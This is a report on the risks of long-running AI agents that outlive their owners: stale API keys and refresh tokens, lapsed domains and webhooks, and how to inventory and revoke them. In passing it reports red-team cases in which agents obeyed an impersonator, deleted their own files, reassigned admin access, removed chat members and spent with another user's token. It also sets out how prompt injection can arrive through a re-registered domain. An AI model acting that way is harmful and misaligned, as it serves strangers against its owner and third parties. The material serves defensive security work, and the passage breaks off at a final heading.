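# Stale credentials and lapsed trust anchors in long-running AI agents

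## What a long-running agent holds and what it trusts

A long-running AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a standing task for weeks or months, usually with nobody watching each run. It might answer a shop's email, reorder stock when it runs low, or pay invoices on the first of the month. Between runs it often does nothing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts an agent as always-on even if it wakes only once a day, provided its behaviour on waking depends on what it kept from earlier sessions. This includes logins and permissions as well as memories.

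An agent's runs start either on a schedule or in response to an event. By default, OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, prompts the model every 30 minutes to read a checklist and deal with anything outstanding. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six OpenClaw agents that were kept going for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. Scheduled jobs often failed to start, and people directly or indirectly prompted most of what the agents did, so the study is better evidence of how agents treat strangers than of how they run unattended for months. An agent that waits for an event may go a very long time without running, but the right message can still start it as long as it stays enabled.

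The owner is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow and who set up its access. An owner is absent when they no longer supervise the agent, whether because they died, left the job, wound up the business or lost the account that controls the agent. An owner who lost the account may still be willing to supervise the agent but unable to. The agent receives no signal when any of this happens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) makes this point about agents that hold their own wallets on a blockchain, where no rule distinguishes a dead owner from a sleeping one. The paper is design fiction, and an ordinary agent on a rented server depends on somebody's payment card. But a card can last for years, and a company's card keeps working after the employee who entered it leaves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the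 underlying problem: "The agent stores the instruction, not the purpose".

The literature often calls the result an orphan. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the word for an AI whose guardian has disappeared, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) uses it for an AI account that stays active after the project it served has ended. A project can end without its owner leaving, so the owner of an orphaned account may still be around.

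### Credentials and trust anchors

An agent with an absent owner is risky for two separate reasons, and they call for opposite remedies.

A credential is a secret that the agent holds and presents to other systems to get permission to act on them. A trust anchor is an outside fact, usually a name or an address, that the agent uses to decide whose messages or content to believe, and therefore who can direct it.

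Suppose Maria runs a small wine importer and has an agent that pays the suppliers. The agent holds a key to the company's payment service, and the key has no expiry date. Maria dies in March. Because the key still works, the agent is still paying invoices in September, including those of a supplier she had meant to drop. The credential is doing harm even though nobody has broken into anything.

The same agent takes instructions from any email address at the company's domain. Nobody renews the domain, and the following spring a stranger registers it, sets up a mailbox in Maria's name and asks the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The agent checks the sender's domain, and it matches. Here the harm comes from a lapsed trust anchor, the domain, which Maria's company no longer owns.

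The remedy for a credential is to revoke it, so that it stops working, and the remedy for a trust anchor is to renew it for as long as anything relies on it. A family or liquidator who treats both alike will get one of them wrong. Cancelling every subscription lets the domain lapse while the agent may still be running, and paying every bill as a precaution keeps the domain but leaves the agent able to spend money.

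The worst case is an agent that still has a working key when a stranger acquires the domain it takes orders from, because the stranger can then use the key through the agent without stealing it. If the agent has no working credentials, the stranger can still give it orders, but the agent can't carry them out. An agent with a working key and sound trust anchors will keep doing its old job, perhaps wastefully, but it won't start working for anyone new.

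### The secrets an agent holds

An API key is a fixed string that identifies a caller to a service. The agent sends it with every request, and the service checks it before carrying out the request. Many keys have no expiry date. They are bearer secrets, which means that whoever holds one can use it from any machine, for anything it permits (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that the service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one, since both present the same string.

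OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The person approves once on a consent screen, and the service issues an access token, which typically works only for a short time. Often it also issues a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets the application get new access tokens without the person present. An agent that works at night relies on the refresh token for continued access, so the short life of each access token offers less protection than it seems to.

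Static secrets remain more common in agent tooling. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or similar personal tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis covered published code rather than running agents, though people build running agents from such code.

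*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) gives little reason to expect a capable model to notice something odd about using the account of a person who has gone. In its experiment, seven agents each had another user's valid token in memory, with no label to show whose it was. All seven used it, each in 28 to 33 of 35 runs; without the stored token, none did. The agents rarely checked whose account they had entered. After logging in with someone else's token, one model looked up the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs and another in 5 of 116. In one run, an agent ignored a label naming the token's owner and bought earbuds with that person's saved card. The experiment concerned living users and mixed-up accounts, but an agent that does not check whose account it is in seems unlikely to check whether that person is alive.

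### The addresses an agent trusts

People register a domain name, such as example.com, for a fixed period and must then renew it. The domain name system (DNS) is the public directory that turns the name into the addresses of machines, including the one that receives its email. Whoever holds the registration controls those directory entries, so if a domain expires and someone else registers it, the new holder receives the mail and visitors meant for the previous one.

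A webhook is a web address that receives automatic messages when something happens. An online shop might send a message to a webhook whenever an order arrives, and that message starts the agent. If the receiving system doesn't check who sent the message, anyone who learns the address can start the agent.

Callback endpoints are web addresses where a service sends results or login codes that the agent requested. If the address is on a domain that has lapsed, the domain's new owner may receive those codes, so losing a trust anchor can also expose a credential.

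An allowlist is a list of senders, domains or destinations that the agent or its platform accepts without further checks. Because the list records names, the agent or platform will still accept a name after a different person has taken it over.

Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. In Ganesan's words, it "turns any text the agent reads into a potential command". This is possible because a language model receives both its owner's orders and the contents of a web page as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. An ordinary prompt injection has to overcome any suspicion the agent has of unfamiliar sources, whereas text that arrives through a trust anchor has the owner's authority from the start.

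A matching display name can be enough for an agent to accept a stranger as its owner, as Shapira and colleagues report. A researcher changed their display name on Discord, a chat service, to match that of the agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent checked the permanent user ID behind the name and rejected the impostor. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. This time it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files on request, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

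In the other case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on a public website under the researcher's account, so the researcher could edit it at any time. The researcher later added a "security test day" and a list of banned members. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down on the test day, and it removed the banned members from the server when asked to enforce the list.

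No address had lapsed in either case, and the stranger controlled the file from the start. But an agent that obeys whatever a file contains will still obey it after the file's address changes hands. A re-registered email domain may be harder to catch than the Discord impostor, whose permanent user ID revealed the impersonation in the first channel. Mail from a re-registered domain does come from that domain, so it will pass a check on the domain alone.

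### Why disabling the owner's login does not stop the agent

When an employee leaves a well-run company, the personnel system records the date, the central login service disables the account, and connected applications receive the update. An article published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes this process as well understood but points out that it does not cover agents, which do not resign and have no manager who notices when they keep permissions they no longer need. The article's figures come largely from companies that sell identity software, but the gap it describes does not depend on them.

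Disabling an employee's login stops that person from signing in, but an agent with its own API key doesn't sign in as that person. It sends the key directly to the payment or mail service, which checks the key and may have no connection to the employer's login system. According to the trade site NHIMG, the agent's credentials remain valid after the employee's account is disabled, and its work continues with no current owner to review or stop it.

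Some automations do stop when their owner leaves. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*, a support page for its Power Automate service, warns that a flow can fail after its owner leaves if it uses connections tied to that person's account. An agent that uses its owner's account may stop working for the same reason, but an agent with its own identity will not. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, recommends giving agents on long tasks a durable identity separate from the user's, so that they can log in by themselves over extended periods. This has benefits, including an audit trail that separates the person's actions from the agent's, but it also removes an accidental safeguard, because the person's departure no longer cuts off the agent's access.

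Vendors have begun to include agents in the routines that run when an employee leaves. In Microsoft's identity product, each agent can have a sponsor, a person answerable for it. When the sponsor leaves, a workflow can email the manager and transfer the sponsorship. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* states that this has no runtime impact on agents, so the agent keeps running under its new sponsor. That suits a business that will keep operating but doesn't help a sole trader's family. Stopping an agent is a separate step. Okta, which sells a rival product, tells administrators that its "kill switch" never triggers automatically. Somebody must disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server by hand.

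Even a correct revocation can leave some access in place. *ResidualAuth* (2026) describes two cases in which an organisation withdraws one agent's access after that agent has passed some of it on to a second. In one case, the second agent's access depended on the withdrawn grant and ends with it. In the other, the organisation had also granted the second agent access directly, and that access survives. Before the withdrawal, the two cases look identical to anyone who inspects only current permissions. South makes a related distinction between revoking an agent's credentials, which ends its current sessions, and removing its identity altogether. An agent with revoked credentials may keep its registration and its standing with other systems.

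### An agent and a script with the same key

Companies have left forgotten scripts running for decades, and a script may hold the same API key as an agent. A script that copies a database every night will keep making the same copy after its owner is gone, until the key stops working or the disk fails. A thief who obtains the key can misuse it whether it came from a script or an agent. But a stranger who acquires the owner's old email domain cannot influence the script by writing to it, because the script does not read mail.

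Surapani and colleagues distinguish agents from conventional service accounts by when actions are chosen. A service account is a login created for software, and the program that uses it is stable and works with resources fixed in advance. An agent turns a goal into actions as it runs. It picks among its tools, what it reads affects its next step, and it may pass part of the job to other agents. An investigator can read a conventional program to work out what it can do with its key, but with an agent it is safer to assume that it might do anything its key and tools allow.

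The contrast has limits. A script that downloads and runs code from a web address will run whatever the address's new holder puts there, because it can't judge the code and refuse. An agent may well refuse, as happened on the Discord impostor's first attempt. But most scripts don't contain a line that downloads and runs code, and a reviewer can find it in those that do, whereas almost any email, ticket or web page that an agent reads can carry an attacker's instructions.

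An agent's access can also grow after its owner has stopped checking it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that was approved to read a calendar but later gains access to email, files or payments. A change in the tools available to the agent is enough to cause this, with no new code to review.

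## Making a list of one agent's credentials and trusted addresses

Nobody can revoke an agent's keys or renew the domains it trusts without first knowing what they are. The owner may never have written them down, and if the agent has gained more access since someone approved it, the original paperwork will be incomplete.

Published templates include some of what this list needs. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the identity company Orchid, recommends recording an agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority and its behaviour when running. He doesn't include the sources the agent trusts. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software, to describe what an agent may do, and includes a field for the inputs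 the agent may trust. Dutta and Moharir filled in the form for 13 open-source agents, and all 13 fitted the format. But its main groups of fields don't include the date a trusted domain lapses or the person who could renew it, which matter most when the agent's owner is absent.

In this invented example, Helen Marsh runs a one-person bookkeeping business and uses an agent for routine work. The agent reads the business's mailbox, enters clients' receipts in an online accounting service and pays the business's own bills, up to £2,000 a month. It follows instructions in any email from Helen's domain, marshbooks.example. A supplier scans paper receipts and, when a batch is ready, starts the agent by sending a message to a webhook. When Helen reconnects the mailbox, the mail provider sends a login code to a callback endpoint on an address she rents from a cloud company. The agent also reads the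 tax authority's website for filing deadlines and a small site run by a retired accountant for exchange rates.

### Where to look

The search starts on the machine that runs the agent. Configuration files name the services it uses, and an environment file, usually called .env, often holds keys in plain text for the software to load at start-up. Other credentials can be scattered. According to *Secrets and storage*, OpenClaw keeps a WhatsApp login in its own file, model keys in one database and OAuth sessions with MCP servers in another, while a Telegram token may be in the configuration, the environment or a separate file. The allowlists of people who may message the agent are in the same credentials folder as the WhatsApp login, so anyone searching there for secrets should copy the allowlists too.

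Two copies of a key can also differ. According to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026), the company's agent software, NemoClaw, stores credentials in a plain-text file but uses an environment variable instead if it finds one. Someone who checked only the file could revoke an old key and leave the live one working.

Some owners use a secret store, a service that keeps keys and releases them to approved programs, so the configuration holds only a reference to each key. Plain-text copies of the keys may remain after the move. OpenClaw's documentation lists four files that may still contain them and describes a built-in audit command that checks for leftovers. An agent that can open these files can read any remaining copies, even if the configuration holds only references.

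The list only needs each key's location and last few characters, which are usually enough to match the key to the provider's records. Including the full keys would give an attacker another place to steal them from.

Helen should next compare the agent's files with each provider's records, because the files show which credentials the agent has but not which ones the provider will accept. Mail and accounting services usually have a page that lists connected apps, and model and payment services usually have one that lists API keys. If a key is on her server but the provider no longer lists it, it has probably stopped working. A key that the provider lists but her server lacks is more worrying, because another program or person may be using it.

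Scheduled jobs may be in the agent's own software, in the operating system or at an outside service that calls the agent. For each job, the list should record what starts it and where it sends its results. The current text of a job matters more than the version the owner first wrote, because the agent may have changed it. OpenClaw's default instructions, for example, allow the agent to edit the checklist it reads at each routine wake-up. The list should also include the current allowlists, both for senders the agent accepts and for destinations it may contact. Whoever makes the list should read the agent's instruction and memory files in full.

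DNS records for the owner's domain show which company receives its mail and which rented machines its other names point to. They don't cover trusted domains that belong to other people, so those have to be collected from the agent's allowlists, prompts and job settings.

Billing accounts come last, as a check on everything else. A year of card statements will show annual charges that might not appear in a single month, but not a domain that Helen paid for several years ago. Free accounts don't appear on statements, and the welcome message in her mailbox may be the only trace of them.

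### The columns, and Helen's list

Each row covers one credential or trusted address. The issuer is whoever makes the item valid, such as the payment service for a payment key or the registrar (the company that sells domain registrations) for a domain. The next column gives the date or event that ends the item's validity if nobody acts. The "Who is notified" column should name a specific mailbox or phone, because a name like "Helen" doesn't show whether the warning goes to an inbox that anyone reads.

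The column for revoking and renewing names a person with a working login, which a relative or liquidator may not have even if they are legally entitled to act. Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) advises companies to decide "who can kill it" in advance. The last column describes what could happen if a stranger had the key or controlled the address. For a trust anchor, that depends on which credentials the agent holds.

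| Item | Issuer | When it lapses | Who is notified | Who can revoke or renew it | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Model provider | No set date; fails if billing stops | Helen's work mailbox | Helen, in the provider account | Run models at Helen's expense |
| Mailbox refresh token | Mail provider | Under the provider's rules | Usually nobody | Helen, on the connected-apps page | Read and send the business's mail |
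| Accounting key | Accounting service | No set date | Nobody | Helen, in the accounting account | Read and alter clients' books |
| Payment key, £2,000 monthly cap | Payment service | No set date | Helen's phone, after each payment | Helen, in the payment account | Pay out money up to the cap, every month |
| Email from marshbooks.example | Domain registrar | When the paid registration ends | Helen's work mailbox | Helen, in the registrar account | Give the agent orders and receive Helen's mail |
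| Supplier's webhook | Agent's software; the supplier sends to it | No set date; open while the server runs | Nobody | Helen, in the agent's settings | Start the agent with a false receipt |
| Callback on a rented address | Cloud company | When the rental ends | Helen's work mailbox | Helen, in the cloud account | Receive login codes meant for the agent |
| Tax authority's website | Tax authority | Unlikely to lapse | Nobody on Helen's side | Only the authority | Give false deadlines or plant instructions |
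| Exchange-rate website | Retired accountant's registrar | When the accountant stops paying | The accountant | Only the accountant | Give false rates or plant instructions |

Filling in the fourth column shows that the warning that marshbooks.example is about to lapse goes to a mailbox on that same domain. If Helen has died, the agent may be the only reader of that warning, and unless she told it to watch for renewal notices, it may well file this one with the newsletters. A second contact address on another domain would fix that, provided someone reads the mail sent there.

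The payment cap limits how fast a stranger can take money but not the total, so someone who used the full allowance for a year would take £24,000. Helen can't renew either of the two websites, so she can only stop the agent from reading them.

### What inventories miss

Some access can be seen in full only on the provider's site. Helen's server contains the refresh token for her mailbox, but the token is a long string that doesn't show a reader what it permits. The provider's page shows whether she agreed to let the agent send mail as well as read it. It may also show a second grant that a search of the server would miss, left over from an earlier installation that she deleted without disconnecting it.

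Companies have a larger version of this problem. Many take their inventory from single sign-on, the central service through which staff log in to other applications, and that inventory would by default miss any product outside the service. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 such third-party products with embedded AI in the environments studied.

A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals suggests where else to search. Respondents said unknown agents most often emerged in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%). Software subscriptions with built-in automation came next at 40%, tied with workflows that developers had made for themselves.

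Trust anchors written in plain language are harder to find. The rule that makes Helen's agent obey email from her domain may exist only as a sentence in its instructions: "Do what Helen asks when she writes from her work address." A scanner that looks for keys will miss that sentence because it contains no secret, and a search for domain names will miss it because it doesn't name one.

The agent may also have written the rule itself. OpenClaw's template instructs the agent to record its user's preferences as directives in one file, and decisions and constraints in its memory. If Helen once remarked in a chat that the retired accountant's rates were better than the bank's, her agent could turn that into a standing rule she has never seen. Shapira and colleagues' editable "constitution" worked similarly, through a link the agent had saved in its memory.

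*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would list system prompts, initial memories and the MCP servers that can feed instructions to an agent. That is the right scope, but the proposal has no working tool. Dutta and Moharir's form records a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The hash would show if somebody rewrote Helen's rule, but not if her domain lapsed, because the rule's text would stay the same.

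So a person has to read these files and list every sender, company and site the agent trusts, then work out the actual address behind each. "Her work address" becomes marshbooks.example in the table. Asking the agent whom it obeys may help, though it could easily leave something out. Comparing the agent's approved purpose with its observed behaviour, as Katmor suggests, also helps if the observation lasts long enough. An agent that prepares a quarterly tax return, for example, may contact the tax authority's site only four times a year.

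The list goes out of date whenever the agent changes. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval when an agent gains a tool or hands work to a sub-agent, or when a tool server changes its descriptions. Software can catch some of these changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 deliberate changes to their agents' entries, such as adding tools or removing an approval step, and their comparison program identified all of them. But every change was to information declared on the form, so the result does not show that the program would notice a new rule in a memory file that nobody had entered there.

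### Dormant agents and missing owners

Helen at least knows she has an agent. Many companies have agents that nobody has used for months. The most detailed figures on them come from Arrakis Security, a startup building a platform to monitor company agents, according to CTech. Its study, published in October 2026, covered thousands of agents in customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) that 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180. The idle agents still had their credentials and connections.

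Across all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning the agent could not verify a request to start it, or accepted requests it should have refused. The configurations of 19% contained keys or tokens that never expire. Someone outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, which carries no proof of who sent the message. If "dormant" in that figure means idle for 60 days, then roughly 19% of enabled agents had been idle that long and could still be started by an outsider.

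A dormant agent may still be in use, since some of the agents run only weekly, monthly or quarterly. A weekly or monthly agent would normally have run within 60 days, so schedules can explain the 76% only to the extent that agents run quarterly or less often. Even a quarterly agent should have run within 180 days, so the 44% is harder to explain by schedules, although some agents may wait for a yearly task or a rare event.

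The sample is a bigger problem because it consists of a vendor's own customers, and companies that have lost track of their agents may be more likely to buy a product that finds them. The published figures also don't count agents whose owners had left. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". That explanation is plausible, but data on idle time alone can't confirm it.

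Token Security, another vendor, similarly found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had not been used since their creation but still had working credentials, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). Many of these were probably experiments that were never put to use, which is a different problem from an agent that remains after its owner is gone, though both leave working credentials behind.

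The best independent evidence on agent ownership comes from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm in their organisation, and 39% did not know whether there was a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA sells courses on AI governance, but it has no agent-monitoring product to promote. The questions were about AI systems in general, so they only indirectly measure how many agents lack an owner.

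Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a smaller Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 professionals, that asked about agents directly. Responsibility for how agents log in was split among security, development, engineering and IT teams, and some organisations had no identifiable owner. Respondents could report several arrangements, and 43% said their agents used shared or generic accounts, while 31% said agents operated under a person's identity. Both arrangements make a list like Helen's harder to act on. Revoking a shared account may break other programs, and an agent that uses a person's account may be indistinguishable from that person in the provider's records.

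In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that companies need a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Few companies have a complete one. In a survey by the AI security vendor WitnessAI, *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), 70% of respondents were using or piloting autonomous agents, but only 18% had formally inventoried all of them. IT Brief UK reports a survey by another vendor, Gravitee, in which 7% of organisations had named a single person accountable for their agents' behaviour.

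Even the 18% may be too high. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 professionals, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least half must have been in both groups. Their confidence may not have been misplaced, since companies with good visibility might find more unknown agents because they look for them. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

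The closest figure for identities whose owners have left is third-hand and not specific to agents. O'Reilly's article cites an analysis, attributed to One Identity and GigaOm, in which 8% of enterprise identities no longer had an owner in the personnel system after their creator left. It also cites a World Economic Forum finding that 51% of organizations had no clear ownership of AI identities, though the owners may have left or never been assigned.

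*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's identity product, Entra Agent ID, requires a sponsor for every agent identity, and that the sponsor may be a group. The rule covers only agents registered there, and Helen, who runs her business alone, would be the sponsor of her own agent.

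## Ending API keys and refresh tokens

Most credentials on Helen's list have no expiry date. The refresh token for her mailbox can expire on its own, under rules set by the mail provider. Those rules vary a lot between providers, and few depend on whether the owner is still there.

### How one approval keeps an agent running

Suppose Google hosts Helen's mailbox. Someone must first register the agent's software with Google, which issues a client ID (a public identifier for the application) and usually a client secret (the application's own password). The agent then sends Helen's browser to a Google page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes, such as reading or sending mail. Helen logs in and approves. Google sends a one-time code to the agent's callback endpoint, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token.

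The agent sends the access token with every request to read or send mail. When that token expires, usually after about an hour, the agent sends Google the refresh token and receives a new access token. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, points out that a refresh token lets the application keep getting access tokens within the authorization the user has already given, but does not renew that authorization. If the authorization has no end date, Helen's single approval also covers every run after her death.

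Some providers replace the refresh token each time the application uses it, which is called rotation. On Slack, an app with rotation switched on gets a new access token every 12 hours, and Slack revokes the old refresh token and issues another. *What invalid_grant actually means, provider by provider* (2026), a guide from the login software company WorkOS, reports that if someone reuses an old refresh token on Salesforce, which runs customer databases, Salesforce also cancels the current refresh token and its access tokens. Microsoft issues a new refresh token at each use but leaves the old one working, so developers have to delete it themselves.

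Rotation helps detect stolen tokens, because if a thief and the agent both hold the same token, one of them will soon present an old copy. It doesn't end the agent's access when the owner is absent, because the agent saves each new token. A relative who inherits the agent and starts a second copy from last month's backup would also present an old token, and at a provider like Salesforce that could accidentally cut off the original agent.

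The agent never has to exchange Helen's API key for another credential, so the payment service can't cut off access by refusing a renewal. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, for example, calls its access keys long-term credentials, and they work until someone deactivates or deletes them.

A credential's name doesn't reliably indicate how long it lasts. A Slack access token comes from an OAuth approval but doesn't expire unless the app uses token rotation. A GitHub personal access token, which a programmer creates by hand to access stored code, looks like an API key but can have an expiration date.

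### Provider rules

WorkOS's guide supplies the QuickBooks row below and Google's six-month limit. QuickBooks is accounting software made by Intuit.

| Credential | Fixed end | Ends if unused | Other events | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google refresh token | Usually none; 7 days if the app is still in testing | After 6 months | A password change ends tokens that cover mail | User, the app or Google |
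| Microsoft refresh token held by a server application | None by default | After 90 days | The user's own password change has no effect | User, administrator or Microsoft |
| GitHub personal access token | The date chosen at creation, if any | After 1 year | Ends if someone publishes it in a public code repository | User or GitHub |
| Slack bot token without rotation | None | No | Survives deactivation of the person who installed the app | Workspace administrator or the app |
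| QuickBooks refresh token | 5 years | After 100 days | Two refreshes at the same moment may end it | User or Intuit |
| AWS access key | None | No | A change to the person's password has no effect | Account administrator |

A family or employer would probably try changing the password first, but this works less often than they might expect. It mostly works for a Google mailbox. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that the change ends both refresh and access tokens for applications that read mail. But programs written in Apps Script, Google's own scripting tool, keep their access even if they read mail. An open connection through IMAP, an older way of reading mail, lasts until its access token expires. A token that covers only some other Google product may also survive.

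Microsoft's rules are harder to guess. Microsoft separates applications that can keep a secret, typically those on a server, from applications on a phone or in a browser. If a user changes their own password, the server applications' refresh tokens keep working. If an administrator resets the password, those tokens end if the reset is done in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center, but not if it is done in the Azure portal. So an employer who uses the Azure portal could lock a departed bookkeeper out of a Microsoft account while the bookkeeper's agent still has access. The separate command that revokes all of a user's refresh tokens is dependable because it works for every type Microsoft lists. For a guest from another organisation, someone has to run that command in the guest's home organisation.

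### Limits on inactivity

Several of these credentials expire after a period without use. This removes forgotten credentials with little effort, but an agent that no longer has an owner can stay active and keep its credentials from expiring.

Watson's draft separates two clocks that providers often run together. One is the inactivity limit, the longest an application may hold a refresh token without exchanging it. The other is the end of the user's authorization, which no amount of activity can postpone. A refresh token then expires at whichever comes first:

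expiry = the earlier of (last exchange + inactivity limit) and (end of authorization)

In the draft's example, the provider sets an inactivity limit of 7 days and the user grants access for 10 days. An application that refreshes on day 2 gets another 7 days. If it refreshes on day 7, it gets only 3 days, because the authorization ends on day 10. An application that first tries to refresh on day 8 fails because the inactivity limit has passed, although the user's authorization has two days left.

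If the authorization has no end date, the token remains valid as long as the gap between uses stays below the limit, no matter how long the owner has been gone. If Helen's agent opens her mailbox every half hour, it never comes close to a 90-day limit.

The agents that lose access this way are the ones that run least often. An agent that files a quarterly return through Xero, another accounting service, would find its refresh token expired each time, because the limit there is 60 days, according to WorkOS. At Microsoft the same agent could narrowly miss the 90-day limit, since a quarter lasts 90 to 92 days. At Google it would keep its access indefinitely. An agent that pays bills daily, and can do far more damage without supervision, would stay within all of these limits.

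Disuse is also counted separately for each credential, so an agent that wakes every half hour but opens the accounts once a year may lose the accounting token while keeping access to the mailbox. Arrakis Security found that dormant agents still had their credentials, but the credential files alone don't show which ones still work. An agent idle for 180 days may hold a Google refresh token that has just stopped working, or is about to, alongside a Slack token and an AWS key that still work.

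A dormant agent's tokens can stay valid if another service refreshes them. Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant* advises developers to refresh each token at least every few days "so it never sits idle for six months". Nango sells a service that does this automatically. The advice is sensible for a business that needs its software to keep working, but it means that a token can look active to Google when neither the owner nor the agent has used it for a year.

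Google applies a similar limit to application registrations. *Usability and safety updates to Google Auth Platform* (Zebarjadi, 2025) announced that Google would delete clients six months after their last token exchange, with a notice to the developer and 30 days to restore them. One working agent is enough to keep its registration active. If the agent is idle, the notice may go to an owner who can't read it, but the unused client is still deleted, which is the right result.

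Providers had a practical reason to let active tokens continue. In 2017, Microsoft set a 90-day inactivity limit on refresh tokens and otherwise let them last "until-revoked". *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) described the aim as removing unnecessary sign-in prompts while keeping security high. Another prompt is a nuisance for a person at a keyboard, but it would end an agent's access if the owner were absent.

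A few credentials expire after a fixed period even if an agent keeps using them. QuickBooks ends a refresh token after five years. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Automated PAT Expiration* describes a stricter policy, under which the department ends every GitHub personal access token after 90 days. If an owner renews a credential each time and then dies at a random point in the cycle, it will stay valid for half the period on average, which is 45 days at the department and two and a half years at QuickBooks.

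The strictest limit may be one that owners run into by mistake. People who set up their own agent often register it with Google themselves and leave the registration in "testing", which makes most refresh tokens expire after seven days. The owner then has to approve the agent again every week, so the agent would lose access to the mailbox within a week of the owner's death. Nango recommends switching the registration to "production" to stop the weekly failures, but this also removes the safeguard.

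### Who can revoke a grant

A user can revoke an OAuth grant from the provider's page of connected apps, but only if they can log in. In a company, an administrator with the right role can do it for them. In Microsoft's system, the ordinary user-management role is enough to disable a non-administrator's account, but disabling an administrator's account takes a more privileged role. A small firm whose only administrator has died may have nobody with either role, and a sole trader like Helen was probably her own administrator.

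The issuer of an API key or refresh token can revoke it at any time. GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when someone publishes them in a public repository. It cannot revoke another company's payment key in the same file, so the company that issued that key has to do so.

The application can also give up its own access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard method. The application sends the token to the provider's revocation endpoint, along with its client ID and, if it has one, its client secret. The provider checks the secret, then confirms that it issued the token to that client. If either check fails, it refuses the request. Otherwise it cancels the token immediately, although the change may take a short time to reach all its servers.

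Because of the second check, having a token isn't enough to revoke it. Someone who finds Helen's refresh token in an old backup, with no record of the client it belongs to, can't use this method. Control of her server is probably enough, because the client ID and secret are usually there too. A liquidator could therefore revoke the mailbox grant without Helen's password, if the law allows it.

A success reply to a cancellation request doesn't prove that the intended token was cancelled. Under the standard, the provider returns the same success code whether it has just cancelled a live token or doesn't recognise the string it was sent, because the submitted token is unusable in both cases. If an application sends a mistyped token, it therefore receives a success code while the real token keeps working. If the provider returns a 503 error, which means the service is unavailable, the application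 should assume that the token still exists and try again later.

### Access that survives revocation

Access tokens the agent already holds may keep working after the refresh token that produced them is revoked. RFC 7009 requires providers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, because some access tokens are hard to revoke. If an access token is a reference to the provider's own records, the provider can end it by deleting the record. But a provider can also put the permissions inside the token and sign them, so that the mail server can check the token without contacting the provider. *Access Token Lifetime*, a guide for developers, explains that a service has no direct way to end a signed token like this, so it keeps the token's lifetime short and waits for it to expire.

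The length of the wait depends on the service. Xero's access tokens last 30 minutes, QuickBooks's last an hour, and Slack's last 12 hours when rotation is on. If the provider doesn't cancel access tokens already issued, an agent that wakes every half hour could run about two more times in an hour and about 24 more times in 12 hours. This matters little when a family is closing a mailbox, but much more if a stranger is giving the agent orders, in which case it makes sense to stop the agent's server before revoking anything.

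Revoking the mailbox grant also doesn't cancel credentials that Helen created separately, such as her payment key, an app password (a password that a user creates for one program) or a second grant from an earlier installation. Providers differ on whether cancelling one token cancels others from the same approval, since RFC 7009 leaves much of this to each provider's policy. Microsoft's old refresh tokens stay valid after use, so a copy in a backup may still work for up to 90 days after the token was issued unless someone revokes all of the user's tokens together.

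The problem grows when agents pass access to one another. Some newer token formats let an agent make a more restricted copy for a second agent without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because the issuer may not know the copies exist. Limiting the number of times a credential works would partly help. A payment credential good for 12 payments would run out after a year of monthly bills, even if nobody remembered to revoke it. But a stranger who obtained it could make all 12 payments in an afternoon, so it would still need a cap on the amount.

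### Why old keys keep working

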